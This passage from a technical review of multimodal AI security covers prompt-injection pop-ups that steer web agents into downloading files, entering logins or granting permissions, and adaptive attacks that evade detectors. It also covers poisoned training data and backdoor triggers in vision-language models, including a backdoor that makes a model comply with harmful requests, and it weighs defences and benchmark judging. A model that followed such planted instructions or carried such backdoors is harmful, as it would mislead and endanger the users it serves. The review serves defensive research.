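JailGuard detected many image jailbreaks, but it flagged these attacks on agents about as rarely as it flagged harmless screenshots. It relies largely on the model refusing some altered copies of an image, and in this test MiniGPT-4 only had to describe each image, so there was nothing to refuse. Faint pixel changes that make another model click a button may also have no effect on MiniGPT-4's description.

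Text detectors also depended on explicit instructions. PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether a piece of text contains a malicious instruction, caught 92% of planted form elements with explicit instructions and none without. Liu and colleagues then rewrote a set of malicious comments to keep their purpose but remove the explicit instructions. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. (The paper's main results give 61% for the original comments.)

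Detection also depends on whether the detector receives the page as text or as a screenshot. No single text detector caught more than 1% of one set of pop-ups, because extra text obscured the instruction, whereas GPT-4o caught 75% of them in screenshots. An operator who can run only one detector would therefore need to know which attacks to expect.

A text classifier trained on malicious comments caught 90% of new comments of the same kind but none of the other attacks. Some image classifiers did better on attacks they weren't trained on, but they also raised more false alarms. One flagged about 20% of harmless screenshots.

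Even a low false alarm rate adds up when an agent reads many pieces of text. The combined text detector wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issue reports. These pages had 6.7 pieces of text on average, so if errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a page is

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7 ≈ 15.5%.

At that rate, an agent that visited ten such pages would have about an 81% chance of at least one interruption.

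### Pop-ups that hide their purpose

Pop-ups in earlier benchmarks such as *VPI-Bench* (2025) openly state the malicious task. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark whose pop-ups look like routine requests to confirm being human, sign in or grant a permission. The button leads to an attacker-controlled address that appears in the HTML but not in the screenshot.

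The researchers combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three possible outcomes: downloading a file, entering login details or granting a permission. This gave 180 pages for each of two types of agent, or 360 in total. The agent had an ordinary task on each site, such as finding the cheapest television or summarising the news. The sites were local copies, and the files and login details were harmless substitutes.

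Both agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. One saw only screenshots and clicked at screen coordinates (the screenshot agent). The other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields (the browser agent). Each agent visited every page three times, and Zhang and colleagues recorded how far the attack progressed:

- **Diversion:** the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- **Engagement:** it clicks, types or otherwise interacts there.
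- **Compromise:** it requests the file, enters text on the sign-in page or grants the permission.

A download needs only one click on the original page, so it counts only towards compromise.

Recording these stages helps show whether a defence made any difference. Without a defence, the browser agent always reached the attacker's sign-in or permission page, but in 15% of runs it did nothing there. Counting only completed attacks could make a useless defence appear to have stopped the attacks in those runs. SnapGuard had a clear effect on the screenshot agent. The agent still reached the attacker's page in 77% of runs with SnapGuard, but SnapGuard stopped it there every time.

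The table shows compromise rates. For the adaptive attacks, another language model revised the wording and appearance of the pop-ups using a description of the defence and its responses.

| Defence | Browser agent: explicit | Concealed, fixed | Concealed, adaptive | Screenshot agent: explicit | Concealed, fixed | Concealed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | – | 82.7% | 92.0% | – |
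| Warning from VPI-Bench | 35.1% | 89.4% | 96.7% | 67.3% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| In-context defence | 36.3% | 90.9% | 95.2% | 0% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% | 0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% | 32.7% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

The explicit pop-ups come from VPI-Bench and call for different actions, so the defended rates in those columns are best compared with the undefended rate above them. Many of the explicit attacks on the browser agent required several steps, which explains why only 35.1% succeeded without a defence. The explicit attacks on the screenshot agent all called for downloads.

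WARD stopped every explicit attack in these columns but hardly any concealed ones, even before the attacker adapted. Its developers designed it to read HTML as well as screenshots, so access to a link's address evidently does not guarantee that a detector will recognise the danger. Adaptation explains only part of the failure, because fixed pop-ups compromised the browser agent about 81% of the time and the screenshot agent 78% of the time, averaged over all the defences tested. Adaptation raised both rates to 92%.

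Some of this increase probably arose because the revised pop-ups were more persuasive to the browser agent, not because they were better at evading defences. One image classifier never flagged the fixed pop-ups, so it could hardly do worse at detecting the revised ones, yet the agent's compromise rate with that classifier still rose from 89.3% to 95.6%.

On the fixed pages, nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a measure of the screenshot's visual complexity, so it was reacting to the pages' plain appearance rather than to the planted requests. In an adaptive test, where the attacker could change that appearance, the browser agent's compromise rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6%.

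DeAction was better at blocking actions clearly unrelated to the task, such as allowing notifications or installing a browser extension. Signing in is harder to judge because many legitimate tasks require it. On the browser agent with DeAction, adaptive attacks that asked for a permission succeeded 43.3% of the time, compared with 74.1% for all attacks. Zhang and colleagues replaced DeAction's original guard model with Qwen3-VL-8B, so the published version might perform differently.

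In-context defence helped the screenshot agent in situations similar to the defence's worked examples, which included refusing to enter login details. The 0% success rate of explicit download attacks may be partly luck, because the agent's first click still landed inside the pop-up on more than half of a larger set of explicit pages, but missed the button on the download pages. The same defence did not help the browser agent.

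None of the detectors raised a false alarm in 60 harmless runs per agent, half of which included an ordinary cookie notice. But DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on the browser agent and 5 of 60 on the screenshot agent, a drawback that weighs heavily against using it to protect the browser agent.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD on their attack pages. The compromise rate fell to 0% on both agents, but the detector then flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups on the browser agent and 38.9% on the screenshot agent, compared with 1.1% before retraining. On harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups, false alarms rose from 0% to 42.1% and 45.6%. The retrained detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The 0% compromise rate is also weak evidence of robustness, because the comparison uses fixed attack pages and the detector had trained on pages from the same benchmark.

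Attackers may not need access to the agent they target. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had compromised Qwen3-VL-8B and showed them to agents that used two other open models, Gemma 4 (12 billion parameters) and Muse Glimmer (30 billion). On average, 84% to 95% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model and type of agent. These rates cover only pages that had already worked, so they overestimate how often a newly written attack would transfer.

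### Developers' results for larger models

The largest commercial models appear much more resistant, although developers test them under different conditions. According to The Decoder, the system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a general prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In the July 2026 card, Anthropic says the model's largest improvement in agent safety is its resistance to prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing.

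Zero successes in 129 scenarios is encouraging, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were independent and representative. Browser agents can also read a page's text directly, so the result may show more about instructions read as text than about those seen in screenshots. Anthropic has since released newer models, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

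Attack success against an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied widely with the type of agent and the number of attempts, according to figures from its February 2026 system card reported by VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

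Developers also differ in whether they test the model alone or the complete product. Anthropic tested its Claude for Chrome browser extension with the model alone, with the old safeguards and with improved ones, against a simulated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. Results for the complete product are more useful to its users, but a company that builds its own agent on the same model may not have the product's safeguards.

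TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 has low failure rates when an attack arrives directly in the chat and higher ones when it arrives through tools or outside content, such as the web pages an agent reads. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, the company acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

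Researchers from Google and Google DeepMind contributed to *Secure-CUA*. Its main evaluation measures how well agents complete ordinary tasks with a new defence, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and two other models. It does not measure how often attacks on those agents succeed.

### Limiting what planted content can change

An operator can limit an agent to the actions its task requires. Summarising the news does not require downloading a file, signing in or granting permissions, so a rule against these three actions should have prevented every compromise on AdaptiveVPI's news pages, however persuasive the pop-up. Zhang and colleagues did not test such rules, which would be harder to apply to a hotel booking because the agent may need to sign in.

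Several tools restrict what an agent can do. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) presents CSAgent, whose rules depend on the user's intent and the state of the application. Choudhary and colleagues describe three others. Progent checks an agent's tool calls and their arguments, CeLLMate controls the browser's web requests, and Prismata controls which parts of a page the agent may operate.

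An agent can still make the wrong choice among the actions its permissions allow. If the shop owner's agent may edit both the Title and Description fields, a permission check will accept either edit, so the review can influence which field the agent changes.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL, a defence for text-based agents, to counter instructions planted on the screen. One model writes a complete plan from the user's request without seeing the screen. A second model reads the screen and answers the plan's questions, such as whether a login page is open or where a button is. Text on the screen can affect these answers but cannot add an action to the plan.

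The planner has to anticipate what the screen might show. Plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for text-based agents with named tools. Planning this way also makes the agent less capable. Foerster and colleagues say that their method retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but they count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve without the defence. The protected agent solved 28% of them with one attempt.

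An attacker can still steer the agent between branches already in the plan. For example, many plans include a step to close a cookie notice, so a fake notice can lead the agent to a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to check the answers, but some attacks got past both checks. Choudhary and colleagues made the second model return the wrong position for a button. In four of five runs, the agent downvoted another post instead of upvoting the one the user had chosen, even though the plan had not changed.

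**Hiding untrusted content.** Secure-CUA also protects the step in which an agent finds a button or field, and it plans one action at a time so that the agent can adapt. In the review example, it works as follows:

1. A browser extension replaces the customer's review, and any other content that outsiders control, with labelled placeholders.
2. A model that sees only this masked page writes a short program for the next action. The program asks for the text of the review and specifies that this text may only go into the Description field.
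3. An isolated model reads the review and returns its text. The program stores the text without showing it to the model that wrote the program.
4. Another model finds the Description field on the masked page.
5. The software checks that the field is suitable, then clicks it and inserts the text.

Let T be the trusted part of the page and U the untrusted part. The program fixes two functions before any model reads U: e, which determines what information to take from U, and g, which determines how to use it. The action is

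a = g(T, e(U)).

Here e(U) is the text of the review, and g always returns "type this text into Description". If the review contains a sentence about the Title field, the agent types that sentence into Description with the rest of the review. Because the model that finds the field never receives U, a misleading advertisement cannot redirect the click either.

Choudhary and colleagues prove that if every step meets both conditions, the whole run does too, even against an attacker who adapts to the agent's earlier actions. The proof assumes that the software works correctly and that the placeholders cover everything an attacker controls. In AdaptiveVPI, the pop-up can appear in an advertising slot. If the rules mark that slot as untrusted, the planning model never receives the pop-up's message. If an attacker inserts a pop-up that the rules treat as part of the site, the guarantee no longer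 applies.

The guarantee also does not cover whether the untrusted information is true. If a user asks for the product with the best reviews, fake reviews can still change the choice, because the program has to use their content.

Choudhary and colleagues tested Secure-CUA on 400 tasks in copies of four types of website, with five runs for each of three frontier models. On average, it completed 53.6% of tasks, compared with 55.1% for an unprotected agent and 13.2% for the CaMeL-based one. The difference from the unprotected agent varied widely between settings. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 20.4 percentage points on one site, while Claude Opus 5 lost up to 13.4 points. The unprotected agent used a single model to choose and locate its actions, so some of the gains may come from splitting those two tasks rather than from the masking.

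Secure-CUA took about 426 seconds per task, roughly three times as long as the unprotected agent, and used 10% more tokens. It also relied on masking rules written by hand for each website, which is practical for a company whose agent works on a few familiar sites but not for an agent that may visit any page on the web.

**Asking the user.** A user can also approve actions before the agent carries them out. Foerster and colleagues note that the user can inspect a complete plan before anything runs, whereas an agent that decides one step at a time would have to keep asking. In either case, the user needs to know what an action will do. If the confirmation shows only that the agent wants to click "Continue", the user cannot tell where the button leads.

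## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker can poison training data just by posting captioned images online, where developers may later collect them. Some models trained on poisoned data misdescribe a subject whenever it appears. Others contain a backdoor, which stays inactive until its trigger is present.

### How a few examples create a false association

Training adjusts a model to produce the text that accompanies each image. If several dozen examples pair the same visual pattern with the same answer, the model can learn to give that answer whenever an image contains the pattern.

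*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) showed that poisoned image-text pairs can look correct. Suppose an attacker wants a model to describe junk food as healthy. The attack pairs pictures of healthy meals with text that accurately calls them healthy, which a reviewer is less likely to notice than a burger captioned as healthy. Faint pixel changes make the encoder's vectors for these pictures resemble its vectors for junk food. The model learns to associate those vectors with healthy food, so it can later describe an unaltered photograph of a burger as healthy.

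Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,500 clean examples and about 50 poisoned ones. The model then gave the wrong name for a politician in more than 95% of test photographs and misidentified a dashboard warning light in more than 80%. Another task tested whether poisoning made the model describe playing video games as good for physical health. Its results are weaker evidence, because a model trained only on clean data already did so for about half the images.

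Shadowcast may work only when it swaps related concepts. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, used it to swap unrelated concepts, and the attack never succeeded.

### Why a poisoned model looks normal

Ordinary test images rarely contain the attacker's trigger or chosen subject. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, poisoning hardly changed scores on two standard sets of image questions. *BackdoorVLM* planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B by poisoning about 1% of its tuning data. The model's score on general image questions fell from 76.7 to about 75, a drop that harmless fine-tuning could also cause.

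A safety test that doesn't include the trigger can make a backdoored model look safer than the original. The original LLaVA complied with 35.6% of the benchmark's harmful requests. A version with one image-triggered jailbreak backdoor complied with none of them when the trigger was absent and 99.7% when it was present.

Image triggers do not always work. A small patch in 1% of the tuning data failed to make LLaVA refuse harmless requests, but the same kind of patch in 5% of the data succeeded more than 99% of the time. When the trigger combined words and an image pattern, the words alone usually activated the backdoor, while the pattern alone almost never did. Testing a combined trigger may therefore reveal little about how the model handles images.

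### Where poison enters, and which defences fit

Developers pretrain encoders on millions of image-caption pairs from the web, too many to inspect by hand. A poisoned encoder can affect every model that reuses it. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in a small CLIP model by poisoning 75 of its 3 million training pairs, and the trigger worked 95% of the time.

Instruction-tuning datasets of questions and answers about images are smaller and usually cleaner than pretraining data, but Shadowcast's poisoned examples can pass a visual check. Ye and colleagues also describe ImgTrojan, which pairs a harmless image with malicious text to weaken a model's safety training.

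A company may upload its own examples to a service that fine-tunes a model for it. If some of those examples came from strangers, they could be poisoned without the company or the service knowing. The service could also be the attacker. In that case, filtering the data before uploading it would not help, and the company would have to examine the finished model.

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* groups poisoning defences by whether they act before, during or after training. The last group includes checks on each input during use:

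| Stage | Defence | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final training run | Remove suspicious examples | The training data |
| During training | Vary the inputs and discourage reliance on fixed patterns | Control over training |
| After training | Search for a trigger; retrain or edit the model | The weights and, for most cleaning methods, some clean examples |
| During use | Detect and suppress the trigger in each input | Access to the input, and sometimes to internal signals |

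### Weakening false links in the encoder

CLIP learns by bringing the vectors of an image and its caption closer together. In Bansal and colleagues' main experiment, 1,500 training images contained a trigger and had captions about bananas, so the encoder learned to place any image with the trigger near "banana", whatever else it showed.

Adding a trigger to an image moved its vector by an average distance of 0.4 in a clean encoder and 1.62 in a poisoned one, where distance is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity.

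Further training on clean pairs hardly weakened the backdoor, probably because pairs without the trigger do not contradict the false link. CleanCLIP therefore adds a second objective:

L = λ₁ L_match + λ₂ L_self.

L_match is CLIP's usual loss for matching images with captions. L_self pulls each image's vector toward that of an altered copy, does the same for each text, and pushes unrelated examples apart. The encoder thus learns to group images by their content, independently of captions. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two losses.

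| Further training on 100,000 clean pairs | Attack success, patch trigger | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 19.1% |
| Image-caption matching only | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| Altered copies only | 0.9% | 13.1% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 18.1% |

Accuracy was low even before the defence because this was a small encoder trained on only 3 million pairs. For a public CLIP model pretrained on 400 million pairs and then poisoned, CleanCLIP reduced attack success from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

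CleanCLIP also needs plenty of clean data. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch attack on the small encoder still succeeded 53% of the time. Using CleanCLIP's two objectives during the original poisoned training lowered the attack's success rate only to 90.7%.

*Perturb and Recover* (2024) pushes the encoder's vectors away from their poisoned values while training on clean image-text pairs to preserve accuracy.

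Bansal and colleagues tested CLIP as a classifier, not as part of a model that writes answers. Cleaning the encoder also cannot remove a false association that instruction tuning has placed in the connector or language model. This was the case in Shadowcast's LLaVA experiments, where the encoder stayed frozen.

### Filtering examples by unusual attention

One way to filter data is to train a model on all of it, then look for examples that the model processes abnormally. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) does this for CLIP by scoring how unusual each image's vector is compared with its neighbours.

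Two filters for instruction-tuned models use attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when producing the next one. Each layer has several attention heads, which calculate these weights separately.

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, introduced BYE, which looks for attention concentrated on a small part of the image. It measures this with entropy,

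H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the share of image attention on token i. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens. If attention is spread evenly over them, H is about 6.4. If four tokens covering a patch receive 90% of it, H falls to about 2.2. BYE removes the examples with abnormally low entropy and trains the model again.

When 10% of the ScienceQA training examples contained a small black square as a trigger, BYE lowered attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 97.3% to 0.05%, and accuracy on clean questions fell from 91.7% to 89.6%. BYE may miss a faint pattern blended into the whole image, because such a trigger need not concentrate the model's attention in one place, so attention entropy can remain high.

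Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) designed *TCAP* to detect such patterns too. It examines how attention is divided between the system instructions, the image and the user's question:

1. Fine-tune the model on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. Run each training example through the model. For every attention head, record the share of attention that each of the three parts receives when the model writes the first token of its answer.
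3. In the last eight layers, find the ten heads whose attention to the system instructions most clearly separates a small group of examples from the rest. These instructions are a useful reference because they stay the same while images and questions vary.
4. Let each of the ten heads vote on whether an example is abnormal, giving more weight to heads that appear reliable.
5. Remove the examples that the combined vote marks as probably poisoned, and fine-tune again on the rest.

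The table shows results on ScienceQA with a blended pattern in 10% of the training examples. Each cell gives attack success, then accuracy on clean questions.

| Model | No filter | BYE | TCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 93.6% / 96.9% | 91.4% / 89.5% | 0.2% / 96.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 96.0% / 89.2% | 100% / 0% | 0.1% / 89.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.2% / 96.6% | 72.4% / 87.7% | 15.6% / 96.7% |

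Filtering the training data with BYE made LLaVA-NeXT unusable. The published detection rates imply that BYE deleted about 5,700 of the 6,218 training examples, that most of the deleted examples were clean, and that nearly all the remaining ones were poisoned. The model apparently learned to give the attacker's answer to every input.

TCAP did much better. On Qwen3-VL, it found 93% of the poisoned examples. The 44 or so it missed made up less than 1% of the remaining data, but they were still enough for the attack to work in 15.6% of attempts.

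TCAP's results also depend heavily on the number of heads it uses. For another whole-image pattern on LLaVA-NeXT, its F1 score was 0.90 with ten heads, 0.62 with eight and 0.01 with six. An operator who does not know which examples are poisoned cannot calculate these scores to choose the best number.

Liu and colleagues tested no poison rate below 5%, although some backdoors work at 1%. At 5%, TCAP found 82% of the examples that used a whole-image pattern as the trigger, and 19% of the examples it flagged were clean. All the attacks tested also taught the model to produce one fixed, conspicuous phrase. A backdoor that subtly changes different answers might leave a weaker trace in the model's attention.

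Poisoned examples are especially difficult to filter when their images and text match. When Bansal and colleagues tested an older detection method on CLIP, it found 65% of the patched images with false captions but only 3 of 1,500 patched images with correct captions. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports that filters found clean-looking poison in preference-training data about as often as random selection would. Shadowcast would probably also be hard for TCAP to detect, because the attack does not rely on a trigger that diverts attention.

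A defence can also correct suspicious training examples instead of deleting them. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) hides the most influential image tokens, has the poisoned model answer again, and replaces the suspicious training answers with the new ones. The method applies to models that generate text by filling in masked words.

### Finding and removing a backdoor in a finished model

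Someone who receives a model without its training data can try to reconstruct the trigger. For each class the model can name, *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) searches for an image change that makes the model assign unrelated pictures to that class. It then selects the class with the most anomalous result. Fine-tuning the model on clean pictures with this change added, but still correctly labelled, reduced attack success to below 10%. *InverTune* (2025) also reconstructs the trigger and uses it to find which internal signals to correct.

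*Assimilation Matters* (2025) tests whether a CLIP-type model contains a backdoor. In one setting, its method detected 92% of the backdoored models, and 87% of the models it flagged were backdoored. A check took about five and a half minutes on average. The method performed worse on SigLIP, a related encoder.

These methods are for CLIP-type models. Searching for a trigger is probably harder in a model that writes free text, because the attacker's target could be any sentence or a general change in behaviour.

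*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this search by examining how fine-tuning changed the weights. Its method, OrthoPurify, uses the same kind of projection as the defences that correct activations, but edits the model permanently.

Let W be the connector's suspicious weights and ΔW their difference from the trusted original weights. The defender briefly trains the original connector on a few clean examples, usually for 2 to 16 steps, and compares the main directions of the two changes. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most directions differed by less than 30°, but one differed by more than 70°. OrthoPurify treats directions that differ by more than 50° as part of the backdoor and removes them:

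W_clean = W − ΔW D Dᵀ,

where the columns of D are the suspicious directions. When Yang and colleagues removed these directions from LLaVA, attack success fell to zero. They also report near-zero rates and preserved ordinary performance on Qwen3-VL-8B. Four older methods based on retraining or pruning left at least 93% of the weight change along the suspicious directions, which may explain why backdoors survive them.

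OrthoPurify needs a trusted copy of the original weights and clean examples from a similar task. Its main tests cover six attacks that all produce the same fixed phrase, so they do not show whether a gradual change in opinion about one subject would produce an equally distinct direction.

### Why checks during use often miss poisoning

In a Shadowcast attack, the user's photograph is clean and the question is ordinary, so noise removal has no perturbation to remove. A guard model would not normally flag the answer "This meal is rich in vitamins" as harmful, even if the photograph shows a burger. Comparing answers across altered copies of the photograph does not help if the model makes the same mistake on each one. Safety fine-tuning against jailbreaks would not correct the mistake either, because it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and an ordinary question about food should be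 answered.

Some backdoors are easier to catch when the model is in use. If the trigger makes the model give openly harmful instructions, a guard that checks the answer can block them without detecting the trigger. Altering the image may also destroy a small trigger in it.

The evidence on altering images is mixed. Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, say that small changes to a trigger's position or colour can greatly reduce attack success. Their training method, RobustIT, therefore randomly changes colours, flips images and varies text, so the model is less likely to learn a fixed pattern. It also suppresses unusually strong responses in the part of the model being trained. They report near-zero attack success with less than 15% training overhead, but only on a model with about 1 billion parameters.

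Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*. Altering pixels weakened a backdoor in CLIP but barely affected one in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The disagreement may come from how strongly the models had learned the trigger. Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of the 3,000 tuning examples, whereas Xun and colleagues assume an attacker can poison at most 5%.

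How well a defence works also depends on the type of image. Rong and colleagues tested ZIP, which cleans each image with a diffusion model before use. On questions about satellite images, it reduced attack success on LLaVA from 99.9% to 5.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.0% to 62.6%. On ScienceQA, 66.5% of attacks still succeeded and accuracy fell by almost 12 percentage points.

CleanSight, a defence by Zhang and colleagues, measures how much each attention head in selected middle layers attends to the image relative to the user's text. If these ratios differ from those for clean examples by more than a set threshold, CleanSight hides the image tokens that receive unusually high attention. The suggested threshold would flag about 1% of the clean examples used to set it. Zhang and colleagues report that CleanSight reduces attack success much more than methods that alter pixels, while preserving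 ordinary performance. However, a backdoor trained on fewer poisoned examples might disturb attention less and be harder to detect.

*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for a sudden, large revision in a model's written reasoning that comes with little sign of uncertainty. Such a revision could reveal a trigger that redirects otherwise sound reasoning, but the method requires access to the reasoning.

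The full vision-language models used in the tests of filtering and backdoor removal described here all had about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tests therefore do not show how well these defences would work on the largest commercial models, whose training data and internal signals outsiders usually cannot examine.

### Effects on other attack families

Removing poisoned examples should have little effect on other attacks, because a model trained on clean data can still misread a perturbed image, answer a request written in a picture or follow instructions on a web page. Rong, Liu, Bansal and their colleagues measured backdoor success and ordinary performance, but did not test these attacks.

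Filtering training data seems to do little to improve refusals. When Zong and colleagues removed unsafe examples from LLaVA's training data, the share of typed harmful questions it answered fell only slightly. Retraining a model to remove a backdoor could even make jailbreaks easier, because training on ordinary image tasks can weaken refusals. Anyone who removes a backdoor this way should repeat the model's safety tests afterwards.

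Transfer in the other direction is more plausible when the poison relies on faint pixel changes. A hardened encoder should map Shadowcast's altered images to vectors closer to their visible content, which would weaken the false association. Xu and colleagues did not test this, but they found that compressing the training images as JPEGs left the attack effective in three of four tasks, so a mild filter is not enough.

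*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) offers indirect support from a different setting, in which a model looks up images in a poisoned database. Diffusion-based cleaning greatly weakened attacks that used perturbed images but barely affected the answers produced by attacks without them. When there was no attack, cleaning lowered accuracy from 82% to 70%.

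## The same defences tested against several kinds of attack

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested a defence against the attacks they designed it for. Two benchmarks, *MMJ-Bench* by Weng and colleagues and *OmniSafeBench-MM* by Jia and colleagues, test several defences against several attacks under the same conditions. They test more directly whether a defence that works against one family of attacks also works against another, but their figures depend heavily on how the researchers decide whether an attack has succeeded.

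### Judges that disagree

Weng and colleagues scored every answer twice. One judge was GPT-4, which saw only the answer and labelled it safe or unsafe. The other was a classifier released with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The table shows attack success averaged over six open models without a defence:

| Attack | Family | GPT-4 as judge | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Text-in-image | 51.7% | 25.1% |
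| MM-SafetyBench | Text-in-image | 39.1% | 22.2% |
| HADES | Text-in-image with pixel changes | 54.1% | 26.4% |
| VisualAdv, average of three versions | Pixel perturbation | 41.7% | 37.6% |
| ImgJP | Pixel perturbation | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| AttackVLM | Pixel perturbation | 42.3% | 38.1% |

HADES is the strongest attack when GPT-4 judges the responses, but weaker than every pixel attack when the classifier does. Weng and colleagues suggest that models often describe the harmful content of an image without doing what the request asks. GPT-4 counts such a description as unsafe, while the classifier may not. The choice of judge therefore matters most for text-in-image attacks. FigStep's success rate on Qwen-VL is 85.5% with one judge and 42.0% with the other.

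Jia and colleagues try to settle such cases with three scores. They count an attack as successful only if the answer scores at least 3 out of 10 for harm and at least 3 out of 5 for both relevance to the request and detail. A description of a weapon would fail on relevance if the user had asked for instructions, and a vague answer would fail on detail. As they acknowledge, a low success rate can then mean either that the model withheld a harmful answer or that it could not write a detailed one. The rule could also miss a short answer that contains the one fact an attacker needs.

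Success rates from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. ImgJP succeeded in 60.0% of attempts on the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 in *MMJ-Bench*, as scored by the HarmBench classifier, and in 15.4% in *OmniSafeBench-MM*. The benchmarks also used different requests, so the difference in scoring may explain only part of the gap.

### Safety wording that counts as a refusal

A method that takes fewer resources is to search answers for words associated with refusal. In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) checked this method on 28,000 answers to harmless questions from their own earlier experiments. The answers came from eight InternVL and Qwen-VL models, each run with seven settings that ranged from no defence to several combined. The keyword search flagged 7,532 answers, or 27%, as refusals. Using a language model to classify the answers,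 they estimated that there were about 138 real refusals, or 0.52% of usable answers.

Most of the error came from one defence, a prompt that tells the model to check whether a request is harmful, illegal or unethical before answering. Models often wrote that the request was none of these things and then answered it. Because the keyword list contained "harmful" and "unethical", the search counted these answers as refusals. Of the 7,376 responses that the search counted as refusals but the judge classed as real answers, 6,648 came from settings with this prompt, and 96% of those repeated the prompt's wording.

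The figure of 138 is a rough estimate. When the judge labelled 580 answers twice, its verdicts matched 95.3% of the time, but it was inconsistent about which of the few suspected refusals were real. It also read only a tenth of the answers that contained no keyword. Even so, the keyword count could be right only if the judge had missed more than 7,000 refusals.

On harmful requests, the same error makes a defence look safer than it is. Adding two safety prompts raised the keyword-based safety score in 27 of 32 combinations of model and test set. Some of those gains may be real, but the keyword search cannot distinguish a refusal from a repeated warning. In a separate sample of 246 answers to harmful requests, it missed 13 of the 43 that the judge considered harmful. The error is concentrated in the settings with safety prompts, so it distorts the comparison between defences.

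### Crediting the defence with the model's own refusals

Even a correctly counted refusal may not come from the defence. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two sources by counting how often a guard's fixed refusal message replaced the model's answer. They tested WildGuard, which reads only text, with InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B on 100 harmful requests per setting:

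| What WildGuard read | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral sentence, with the request in the image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| A disguised typed request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last setting cannot occur in real use, because an operator never receives the plain version of a disguised request. It can easily occur in a benchmark that stores both versions in each record. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found this structure in released test code, though they did not identify any published result from another team that it had inflated. In their own tests, ECSO, a defence that answers again from a caption of the image, appeared to lower the success rate of one attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 63 percentage points when ECSO's internal steps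 received the plain request. When those steps received the attacker's version, the reduction was 3 points and could have been due to chance.

They also tested transfer by sending the same undisguised requests as typed text and as text in an image. Two text guards, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, blocked 100 and 81 of the 100 typed requests, but none of the images. GuardReasoner-VL, which reads images, blocked 99 of each. Qwen3-VL-8B refused most of the requests by itself, so the attack success rate was at most 4% with any of the guards, which made even those that blocked no images appear effective. On Pixtral-12B, which answered many of the requests, 60% of the image requests succeeded without a guard, 59% and 61% with the two text guards, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

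A defence's measured benefit depends on how much the protected model already refuses. If the model refuses every obviously harmful request, a guard can lower the attack success rate only by catching harmful requests that the model failed to recognise.

### MMJ-Bench leaves the transfer tests empty

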